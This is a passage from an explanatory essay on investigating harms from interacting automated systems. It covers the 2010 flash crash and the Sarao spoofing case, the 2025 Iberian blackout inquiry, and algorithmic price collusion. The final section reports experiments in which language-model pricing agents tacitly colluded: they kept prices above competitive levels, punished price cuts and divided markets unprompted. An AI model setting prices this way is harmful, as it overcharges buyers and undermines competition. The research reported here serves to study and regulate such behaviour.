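The programs may still have done harm, because the same behaviour can have different effects in a different market. Even on the calm days, prices tended to rise just after high-frequency traders bought and fall just after they sold. One reason was that these firms were quick to take the last contracts available at a price. They made 34% of all purchases that accepted the best price on offer, but 58% of those for the last 100 contracts before that price went up. They did much the same when prices were falling, and again on 6 May. In a market with plenty of buyers, this habit costs slower traders a little money. With few buyers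 left, it could plausibly have made the fall faster.

A 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The abstract of the version accepted for publication in 2016 drops that conclusion and reports only that these traders' trading pattern did not change. The two statements are compatible, but they give very different impressions of who was to blame.

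The study has two other limits. Its data cover only completed trades, so they can't be used to identify which firms withdrew offers to buy. The study's agreement with the official account also should not count as a separate finding, because the CFTC and SEC staff had relied partly on the study's first draft for their account of events in the E-Mini, and some of its authors had worked for the CFTC.

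### The breakdown of arbitrage

Menkveld and Yueshen emphasize the links between markets. Suppose someone in Chicago wants to sell 1,000 E-Minis and local investors want only 300. Normally arbitrageurs buy the other 700 and sell a matching amount of SPY in New York, which in effect connects the seller to buyers there. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to find buyers for all 1,000 in Chicago, and the price must fall until investors there are willing to buy them.

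As evidence of such a breakdown, Menkveld (2017) reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that prices drifted unusually far apart seconds before they plunged. The E-Mini and SPY diverged, and so did prices for the same share on different exchanges, among the 31 shares in the index that crashed most heavily. 3M's price on one exchange, BATS, began to diverge from its price on the others right before the steepest drop. Yueshen adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

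Menkveld and Yueshen put the breakdown between the E-Mini and SPY at about 2:44:27, when the E-Mini had already been falling for some three minutes. The breakdown therefore can't have started the fall, though it did come before the last and steepest part. They call their evidence "suggestive", and Menkveld describes the breakdown as a potentially important contributing factor, which seems about right.

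It is also unclear why the arbitrageurs stopped. Yueshen mentions that a technical fault, such as a problem with cables, can disconnect markets. But Aldrich and colleagues found that the normal millisecond responses between Chicago and Nasdaq continued for a full minute after arbitrage had broken down, which makes a fault on that route unlikely. They suspect that the arbitrageurs eventually could not take on any more trades, even though each one looked profitable. The price moved in only one direction, so the firms had few chances to unwind the trades they had already made. If so, the fall in prices caused the breakdown in arbitrage, which then helped cause the later stages of the fall.

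Yueshen calls the large seller a victim of the crash. The seller sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, when the E-Mini was at times more than 1% cheaper than SPY, and he estimates that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

A study by Ananth Madhavan, summarized by the CFA Institute, found that the scattering of trading across many venues helps explain the extreme price movements. For example, some of the ETFs that traded at stub quotes were among those whose trading was most scattered. Scattered trading better explains the damage in shares and ETFs than the fall in the E-Mini, which trades on a single exchange.

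### A simulated crash, and prices that arrived late

Aldrich and colleagues used finer data than the regulators' staff had. For the E-Mini, they had the orders waiting at the ten best prices on each side of the market, timestamped to the millisecond. They concluded that the official explanation was consistent with these data and built a simulation to show how it could work.

The simulated market has two high-frequency traders and one participant who represents everyone else by buying, selling or posting offers at random. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks (the smallest price steps) over two turns, the high-frequency traders sell to everyone bidding the best price, then offer to buy one tick lower. If nobody else steps in, they pass contracts back and forth while the price falls. They do the reverse when the price rises. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times at each setting,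 with each run covering 17 minutes of trading, and counted a crash whenever the price moved by more than 5% in either direction within about a minute. They then repeated this with 54% of the random participant's activity on the selling side, to represent Waddell & Reed.

| Chance that an ordinary trader acts on each turn | Runs that crashed with balanced trading | Runs that crashed with extra selling |
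|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The number of ordinary traders affects the odds of a crash here more than the extra selling does. When there are many, even heavy selling rarely causes a crash, and when there are few, a crash is likely even without the extra selling. The large seller makes a crash more likely, but in many runs it would not be a but-for cause.

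The simulation is weak evidence about the actual crash because its designers gave the high-frequency traders a rule that produces this kind of slide. The designers say that the rule does not accurately describe such firms and that other models could produce similar crashes. But the simulation does show that the official explanation is coherent, which critics had doubted.

The same researchers also found delays in trade reporting that the official account had missed. Firms have to report off-exchange trades to the public record of prices, and in 2010 they had 90 seconds to do so. These trades made up about 18% of SPY's volume on 6 May. From 2:42:45 some of the reports arrived later and later, so the public record jumped between current and old prices. The old prices carried no warning label until 2:46:18, when the delay reached 90 seconds and the rules required one. SPY's reported price varied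 by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times on 6 May, but never did so on most of the other days the researchers examined.

Programs that relied on this record may have stopped trading because they could not tell what the price was. This would fit with interviews in which firms told the SEC they had doubted the prices on their screens. But the delays may have been only a symptom of very heavy trading. They began after prices started to fall, so at most they made the fall worse. Aldrich and colleagues call their own observations on this "preliminary and tenuous".

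If the late prices drove traders away, CME's five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery than the official account concluded. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after the pause and began to rise only when the late reports stopped for a few seconds. They suggest that the pause may have helped indirectly, by giving the firms sending late reports time to catch up.

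### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, at the request of the United States, British police arrested Sarao, who traded E-Minis from a house near Heathrow Airport. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means trying to mislead other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel.

His program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of the fourth- to seventh-best prices, according to the criminal complaint. Other traders could see these 2,400 contracts, but they were far enough from the current price that nobody would normally buy them. Anyone who believed the offers were real would expect a lot of selling and might lower their own prices. The CFTC, which sued Sarao separately, said the E-Mini's price dipped while the program was running and typically rebounded when he switched it off, so he could profit from the difference. US authorities put his net profit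 on the day of the crash at $879,018.

The CFTC said that Sarao's orders that day put between $170 million and more than $200 million of downward pressure on the price, and for a time made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement, Aitan Goelman, as saying that Sarao was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was "one of the conditions that led to the flash crash".

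Aldrich and colleagues largely accept that orders were imbalanced, but dispute that this had much effect. In the hour before the crash, sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders at prices some distance from the market, which is consistent with what Sarao was accused of. Orders at the four best prices on each side were fairly balanced.

To test this, the researchers used data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to measure how well the imbalance at each level predicted the change in price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the fourth- to seventh-best prices were associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the E-Mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May, which could mean that Sarao was active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.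 The effects were also tiny in a second model, which followed them for about two minutes. The researchers concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that his spoofing could have caused the crash.

Their headline comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a five-second effect against a fall that took minutes. The CFTC said Sarao's program had been running for more than two hours before the fall. If his orders had pushed the price down by 0.0135 basis points every five seconds for two hours, the total would be about 19 basis points, still less than 4% of the fall.

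A stronger reply on the government's behalf is that an average over 34 mostly ordinary days reveals little about a market close to collapse. A few programs may have treated the deeper orders as a warning and withdrawn, and other programs may then have withdrawn too. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can disprove this after the fact, but they point out that by the same reasoning almost any trader active that afternoon might have triggered the crash. The argument therefore gives little reason to single out Sarao.

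None of this went to trial. Sarao faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of almost 400 years in prison, according to Wccftech's *Did Navinder Sarao Cause the 2010 Flash Crash?*. He lost his last challenge to extradition at the High Court in London in October 2016. The following month he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to give up about $12.8 million in profits. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time, because he had helped them extensively with other cases.

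### Guilty of spoofing, but not necessarily of the crash

Sarao could be guilty whether or not he contributed to the crash, because neither offence he admitted requires one. Spoofing is placing an order while intending to cancel it, and it is a crime even if no other trader reacts. Wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud people by electronic communication, but the scheme need not succeed. The spoofing count could not have covered the day of the crash, because Congress did not explicitly ban spoofing until July 2010. Knight Capital similarly broke the market-access rule for a year before its server caused any losses.

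His profits don't show whether he caused the crash either. Aldrich and colleagues accept that he may sometimes have created artificial prices. The average effect they measured was less than 1/150 of a tick, the smallest possible price move in the E-Mini, so his orders could still have occasionally moved the price by a full tick. A fast trader with a large position could make money from such moves without endangering the market.

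The crash could still have affected his punishment. US sentencing guidelines for fraud take into account the financial harm that resulted from the offence and the offender could reasonably have foreseen. Aldrich and colleagues argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without him. The government alleged that he had manipulated prices on at least twelve days, and only one of them ended in a crash. The argument seems convincing, because someone who has done the same thing many times, even dishonestly, with small effects has little reason to expect a trillion-dollar plunge the next time.

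### Disputes of fact and disputes over "the cause"

After a forest fire, a police officer looking for someone to charge may blame a dropped cigarette, while a forester who wants to prevent the next fire may blame years of uncleared brush. They can still agree that both were necessary for the fire.

Much of the dispute over the flash crash is about which conditions to emphasize. Menkveld and Yueshen do not dispute that Waddell & Reed sold 75,000 contracts, but they emphasize the links between markets because a large sale is more dangerous when those links fail. Easley and colleagues emphasize the departure of market makers, and the official account emphasizes the order that arrived when buyers were already scarce. All of these conditions could have contributed under the NESS test, and calling one of them "the cause" is partly a decision about what to fix. A regulator who blames the order will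 want rules for selling algorithms, while one who blames the links will watch for prices diverging between exchanges.

The dispute about Sarao is different because it is about a question of fact, whether he contributed to the crash at all. If spoofing helped to cause the crash, prosecuting spoofers makes another crash less likely. Aldrich and colleagues worry that regulators who believe this will prosecute spoofers instead of repairing the market.

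Researchers now broadly agree that the market was under strain before the large order arrived, that short-term traders could not hold anywhere near 75,000 contracts, and that arbitrage failed during the crash. There is also strong evidence against the claim that VPIN gave a unique warning, and against Nanex's claim about how the seller traded. Nobody has established whether the crash would have happened without the large order, whether the late price reports drove buyers away, or how much the five-second pause helped. Sarao's contribution was probably negligible, but nobody can rule out a larger one.

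More trading data would probably not resolve these questions. Aldrich and colleagues had the E-Mini's orders, timed to the millisecond, but not the programs that placed them. Without those programs, nobody can simulate the afternoon with one trader removed to see how the others would have reacted.

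## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage. Power plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment when their voltage passed a set level, much as trading firms' systems had paused in 2010 when prices moved too fast. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

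A European rule already required an inquiry into any grid failure above a certain size, whereas American regulators had to improvise their investigation in 2010. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an expert panel under the European rule. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

### Why high voltage can spread

Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure on a line. Too much can damage equipment, so power plants have protection systems that disconnect them from the grid above a chosen voltage, sometimes after a short delay.

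Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many power plants can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switch on when the voltage is high. When a plant that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage nearby therefore rises.

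Suppose ten plants are set to disconnect at 431, 432, 433 kilovolts (kV) and so on up to 440, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. The voltage is stable at 430 kV until a small disturbance adds 1 kV and the first plant disconnects. This raises the voltage to 433 kV, so two more plants disconnect. The voltage then rises to 437 kV and four more disconnect, which raises it to 445 kV and causes the last three to disconnect. If each disconnection had added only 0.5 kV, the cascade would have stopped after one plant. The settings are the same in both cases, and each is a sensible way to protect one plant.

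The Spanish grid had little voltage margin for such disturbances. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, Spanish rules let the main 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

### From 12:03 to 12:33

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid swung back and forth from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. They had to switch these back on manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's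 press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they also absorbed less of it, even though the voltage was rising. The required amount did not depend on voltage, much as the seller's 9% rule in the flash crash did not depend on price.

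| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants cut output or disconnect, and net demand on local grids rises | about 525 MW in total |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
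| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting power, stops | |

Spain had lost about 2,500 MW by 12:33:18, while no plant in Portugal had yet disconnected.

The Granada transformer was disconnected by its overvoltage protection. But *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, gives the voltage on the transformer's transmission side as 417.9 kV, which is within even the stricter European limit. The problem was probably in the local network behind the transformer or in the transformer's settings. The panel found that many plants' protection settings did not meet the requirements. Some plants disconnected at too low a voltage, and others disconnected instantly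 when a short delay would have let the spike pass.

Both countries had an automatic defence against grid collapse, and it worked as designed. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which usually means generation is too low. It could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and it may have made the cascade worse, because some of the disconnected customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power.

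### Several causes, some of them tested

The panel described the blackout as a "perfect storm of multiple factors", Euronews reported (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). These included the narrow voltage margin, the fixed-proportion rule, the manual reactors, the faulty protection settings and poor voltage control by conventional plants, none of which would have brought down the grid alone.

The panel used simulations to test some of these factors. It found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. These simulations are useful because they apply the but-for test to a whole grid. Nobody could do this for the flash crash. Engineers could do it for the blackout because they know the physics of a grid and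 can look up most of the settings.

### Who blamed whom

The Spanish government published its own report on 17 June 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Blackout on Iberian Peninsula, ENTSO-E presents its preliminary report on incident*, the government stressed the blackout's "multifactorial origin" and acknowledged poor planning by Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid.

A day later Red Eléctrica (2025) released its own analysis, saying that its daily planning always assumed power plants would meet their legal obligations. Its owner, Redeia, blamed plants that had failed to help control the voltage, while the power companies criticized Red Eléctrica's planning (The Sun (Malaysia), *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*). The companies still blamed Red Eléctrica a year later. Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, said that it had run the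 grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite repeated warnings about voltage control (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

There is evidence for both accusations. The panel found that several large conventional plants had met their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, though Spanish rules set no financial penalty for falling short. In support of the other accusation, Gouverneur notes that a plant in Andalusia scheduled for 28 April became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

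Perhaps the blackout would not have happened if either the plants had performed properly or the plan had been more cautious. In that case, the plan and the plants' poor performance were both but-for causes, as each of the three sellers was, and neither side can clear itself by blaming the other.

The panel left liability to national authorities, which have taken much longer. If it had waited for a finding of fault, its recommendations would still be pending. In June 2026, Spain's regulator, the CNMC, had still not decided on possible fines of €558 million, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the CNMC expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The first penalties it has proposed are for minor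 infringements, which carry fines of up to €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases allege very serious infringements, and two of those are against Redeia and the power company Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

### An inquiry triggered by size

European grid operators grade incidents on a scale that goes up to 3, and incidents at level 2 or 3 require an expert panel. ENTSO-E's *Incident Classification Scale Methodology* (2025), a proposed update to the scale's rules, repeats EU law's definition of a blackout. A grid is in blackout if it loses more than half its load, or if it has no voltage for at least three minutes and the operator has to start restoring it. A blackout is always level 3, while a loss of 10% to 50% of load is level 2 in most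 of Europe.

These thresholds don't depend on a cause, a malfunction or a broken rule. The same procedure applied in July 2025, when the Czech grid lost about 28% of its consumption. That incident began with a broken wire, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Investigators therefore had an obvious place to start, but they still had to explain why losing one line had caused such wide disruption.

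The duty to report falls on the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which can recognize a reportable event more easily than each of the four sellers could. The owner of a solar plant near Badajoz knew only that the plant had disconnected, but Red Eléctrica knew that Spain had lost power.

A trigger based on misbehaviour might have missed the main problem. A section of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) explains that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not count. The earlier power swings did not count as violations either.

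A size threshold can exclude near misses. The sudden loss of more than 3,000 MW of generation counts as level 2. If the cascade had stopped at 12:33:18, with 2,500 MW gone, there might have been no European inquiry, although the same faults would have been present. The panel recommended that operators examine every unexpected plant disconnection, even on a normal day.

### Who investigated, and with what data

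By the end the panel had 49 members. Its leaders were engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected. The other members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators in 12 countries and the EU's energy regulator, ACER. Red Eléctrica had one seat and the CNMC had three, but the power companies had none.

The companies objected that Red Eléctrica was helping to investigate an event it might have caused. ENTSO-E replied in its *Response to Comments Received* (2025) that nobody else knew the Spanish grid as well, and that Red Eléctrica was not conducting the investigation or its deliberations. That knowledge is a good reason to question Red Eléctrica's engineers at length, but a weaker reason to make one of them a member of the panel. Still, the seat evidently didn't protect the company from all criticism, since the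 panel's list of causes includes the manual reactors.

Grid operators had a legal duty to supply data, which could include forecasts, measurements, recordings from protection equipment and control-room logs. Getting data from everyone else was harder. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked Spain's energy minister for help in a letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), because Spanish power companies and local network operators were reluctant to share their data, citing confidentiality. The companies later complained that Red Eléctrica had also cited confidentiality when it refused to give them its estimate of the state of the whole grid at the time of the blackout.

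The panel sent about 150 formal requests over five months, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Klaus Kaschnitz, one of its leaders, said that "some data simply doesn't exist", mainly for small units such as household solar panels. Some information from Spanish companies was still missing when the factual report came out, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that nobody yet knew why the plants at the two substations near Badajoz had disconnected.

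The factual report took 158 days, slightly longer than the official account of the flash crash, and the final report took 326. ENTSO-E's proposed update gives companies 14 days to answer a request or explain the delay. But ENTSO-E cannot fine a company that ignores the deadline, because national regulators handle penalties. The panel also wanted a permanent agreement on sharing data, so that the next investigation would not have to begin with legal negotiations.

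### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The panel knew where to send its requests because a large power plant has a known owner and a fixed connection to the grid. Investigators of a harm caused by interacting AI agents might not know where to send theirs, because an agent on the internet may have no registered owner, and the agents it deals with may have no record of which company's model it runs on.

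Grid equipment also behaves predictably. If a protection system disconnects a plant at 435 kV after half a second, engineers can simulate the event with those settings and then with different ones. An agent's response depends on its model, its instructions and everything it has read so far, and may differ on a second run. Even with complete logs, investigators might not be able to tell what would have happened without the agent.

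The panel could also compare each plant's behavior with a technical standard. Spanish rules specified how long a plant should stay connected, so the panel could find that one had disconnected too early. If no standard covers what an agent should do when other agents start behaving erratically, investigators can describe what it did but will struggle to call it a defect. But standards can also contribute to a failure, as the fixed-proportion rule did in this blackout.

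A rule that triggers an investigation when harm reaches a certain size is also harder to write for AI agents. One operator could measure the load Spain lost, but harm among agents might consist of small losses at hundreds of unrelated companies. Proposals for a similar investigating body for AI would have to specify who would add up these losses.

Household solar panels are probably the closest match to AI agents in this case. They are numerous, each has little effect alone, and grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them. Their owners had nothing useful to report. The investigators learned how the solar panels had behaved from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect the panels to the grid. The manufacturers' data linked rising voltage on the main grid with disconnections of rooftop panels. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it may have records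 from thousands of deployers, each of which noticed nothing unusual.

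## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Harm from interacting systems can build up over years, whereas the flash crash and the Iberian blackout each took minutes. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road let software set their prices, and the two programs settle on prices a few cents higher than before, so drivers pay a little more for every tank. Neither program has malfunctioned, since each earns more for its owner, and no one could have reported an incident on any particular day.

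Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Unlike ordinary price-fixing, tacit collusion requires no agreement between competitors. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts.

### Why undercutting stops paying

Suppose two stations each choose a high or a low price every day. Each makes €100 a day if both choose the high price and €60 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, it takes most of the customers and makes €140, while the other makes €20.

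On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges. If each station maximized only that day's profit, both would charge the low price, which is the competitive outcome.

Now suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price for five days and then going back up. A station that undercuts makes an extra €40 a day until the rival reacts, then €40 a day less than before during the five-day price war.

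| Days before the rival reacts | Extra profit from undercutting | Profit lost in the price war | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | €200 | −€160 |
| 3 | €120 | €200 | −€80 |
| 5 | €200 | €200 | €0 |
| 7 | €280 | €200 | +€80 |

Clark and Ershov (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the faster firms can detect and punish a price cut, the less reason any of them has to try one. A price cut that is profitable against a manager who checks competitors' prices once a week is therefore unprofitable against software that checks every hour.

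### Programs that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn the price war by trial and error, without anyone programming it. The simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations, so each program had 3,375 scores.

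After each period, the program updates the score for the price it just charged. It moves the score part of the way towards the profit it made plus the best score available in the new situation, which is discounted because it reflects later profit. It usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes.

In the petrol example, suppose that profit counts for 10% less with each day of delay. Charging the high price forever is then worth 100/(1 − 0.9), or €1,000. Undercutting once, against a rival that reacts the next day, is worth €140 on the first day, about €221 over the price war and about €531 after prices recover. The total is about €893, so a program will keep charging the high price once its scores are close to these values, even though its table contains only scores for prices and no plan to collude.

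Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, what a monopolist owning both sellers would earn. Across the settings they tried, pairs of programs averaged between 70% and 90%. They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first lost more money than it gained from the cut.

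Profits fell close to the competitive level when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that they could not punish a price cut, and also when the programs gave little weight to future profit. This is good evidence that punishment was keeping prices up, and that the high prices were not just a result of the programs learning badly. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Profits were at 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

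The obvious weakness is that the programs take so long to settle. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models as sellers

Language models are trained on a good deal of text about business, so they don't have to learn pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's prices in a market like Calvano's. In each of 300 periods, the model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

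The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. A lawyer would probably not object to either version. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

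To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to points in finished runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the notes influence the price. But concern about price wars can explain only part of the high prices, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

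In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The sellers captured about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, so the newer model still colluded, though less successfully than GPT-4 had. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models also divided markets between them without being told to, in a simulation where sellers chose how much of several products to supply.

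The deployer's choices can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Even so, language models that set a price each period and could see the rival's past prices kept prices high. Models that saw only summaries of past results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods drove prices down almost to the competitive level. In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history made the most difference. A developer that examined only its model would not know which of these outcomes to expect.

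In one run, a language model competed with a simple program that raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it by one step after making none. From the third period on, the model charged the same price as the program. Each tie split the customers, so the program made a sale and raised its price, and the model followed. By period 21, both were charging the highest price allowed. The program would have lowered its price if a rival had undercut it.

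### Do high prices survive when the sellers differ?

Most of these experiments matched a program against a copy of itself, but real competitors may buy different software and give it different instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences matter, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to value future profits.

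| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
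| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some economists also argue that Q-learning programs only appear to collude because they stop experimenting too early, according to Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Bichler and colleagues found that most standard learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price when products were identical. High prices can also attract a better competitor. In one of their experiments, an algorithm that stayed just below a language model's price took 71% of the profits, and the language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

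Lee's experiment is the best evidence that sellers can collude despite their differences. It used markets with four sellers, each run by the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive.

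Blame is also hard to assign in the mixed markets. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to pull market prices up, but DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and made more money. An authority that punished the seller leading the increase would miss the sellers that gained most from it.

As sceptics point out, collusion depends on details such as the number of sellers and what each can observe. This makes it hard to predict but not necessarily rare, and simulations cannot establish how common it is in real markets. In an article on the competition policy site CPI, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk but said its seriousness was still difficult to assess. The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations.

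### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Pricing software can use the same data to track competitors' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the data to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

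No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain that they looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

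Stations that adopted pricing algorithms might have raised their margins anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for head office's encouragement to adopt, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

A draft of a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that in postcodes with two petrol stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted a pricing algorithm, but rose if both did. In the final version, margins in markets with two or three stations were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. In a two-station market, margins therefore probably would not have risen if either station had not adopted, although each had only bought a legal product and used it as intended.

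The draft estimated that prices rose by about 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs were learning. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This pattern resembles the punishment in Calvano's simulations, and better demand forecasts would not obviously produce it.

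The study has important limits. A station could have changed its habits for another reason, and a brand that promoted the software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. Some of the estimates also changed between versions. The draft used three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%. The estimate for markets where every station adopted the software changed much less, and was 38% in the draft. The researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, and they stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. Even so, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the case as a harm that EU incident rules could miss.

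### A law against agreements

Competition authorities usually prosecute collusion by using evidence such as emails or meeting records to prove that companies agreed. Two programs that each learn to avoid a price war leave no such evidence, because there was no agreement. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries.

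There are good reasons for requiring an agreement. A shopkeeper who notices that every price cut starts a price war may sensibly stop cutting prices, and a court could hardly order the shopkeeper to ignore this. High prices alone are also weak evidence of collusion, since higher costs or stronger demand can cause them.

One proposal is to prohibit the pricing rules that sustain collusion, rather than only the agreement to collude. Clark and Ershov argue that this is more practical for software than for people, because the rules are written in the code. That may be true of simple programs, but a language model has no line of code that makes it punish price cuts, and Fish and colleagues showed that an innocent-looking sentence in the model's instructions can substantially change the prices it sets.

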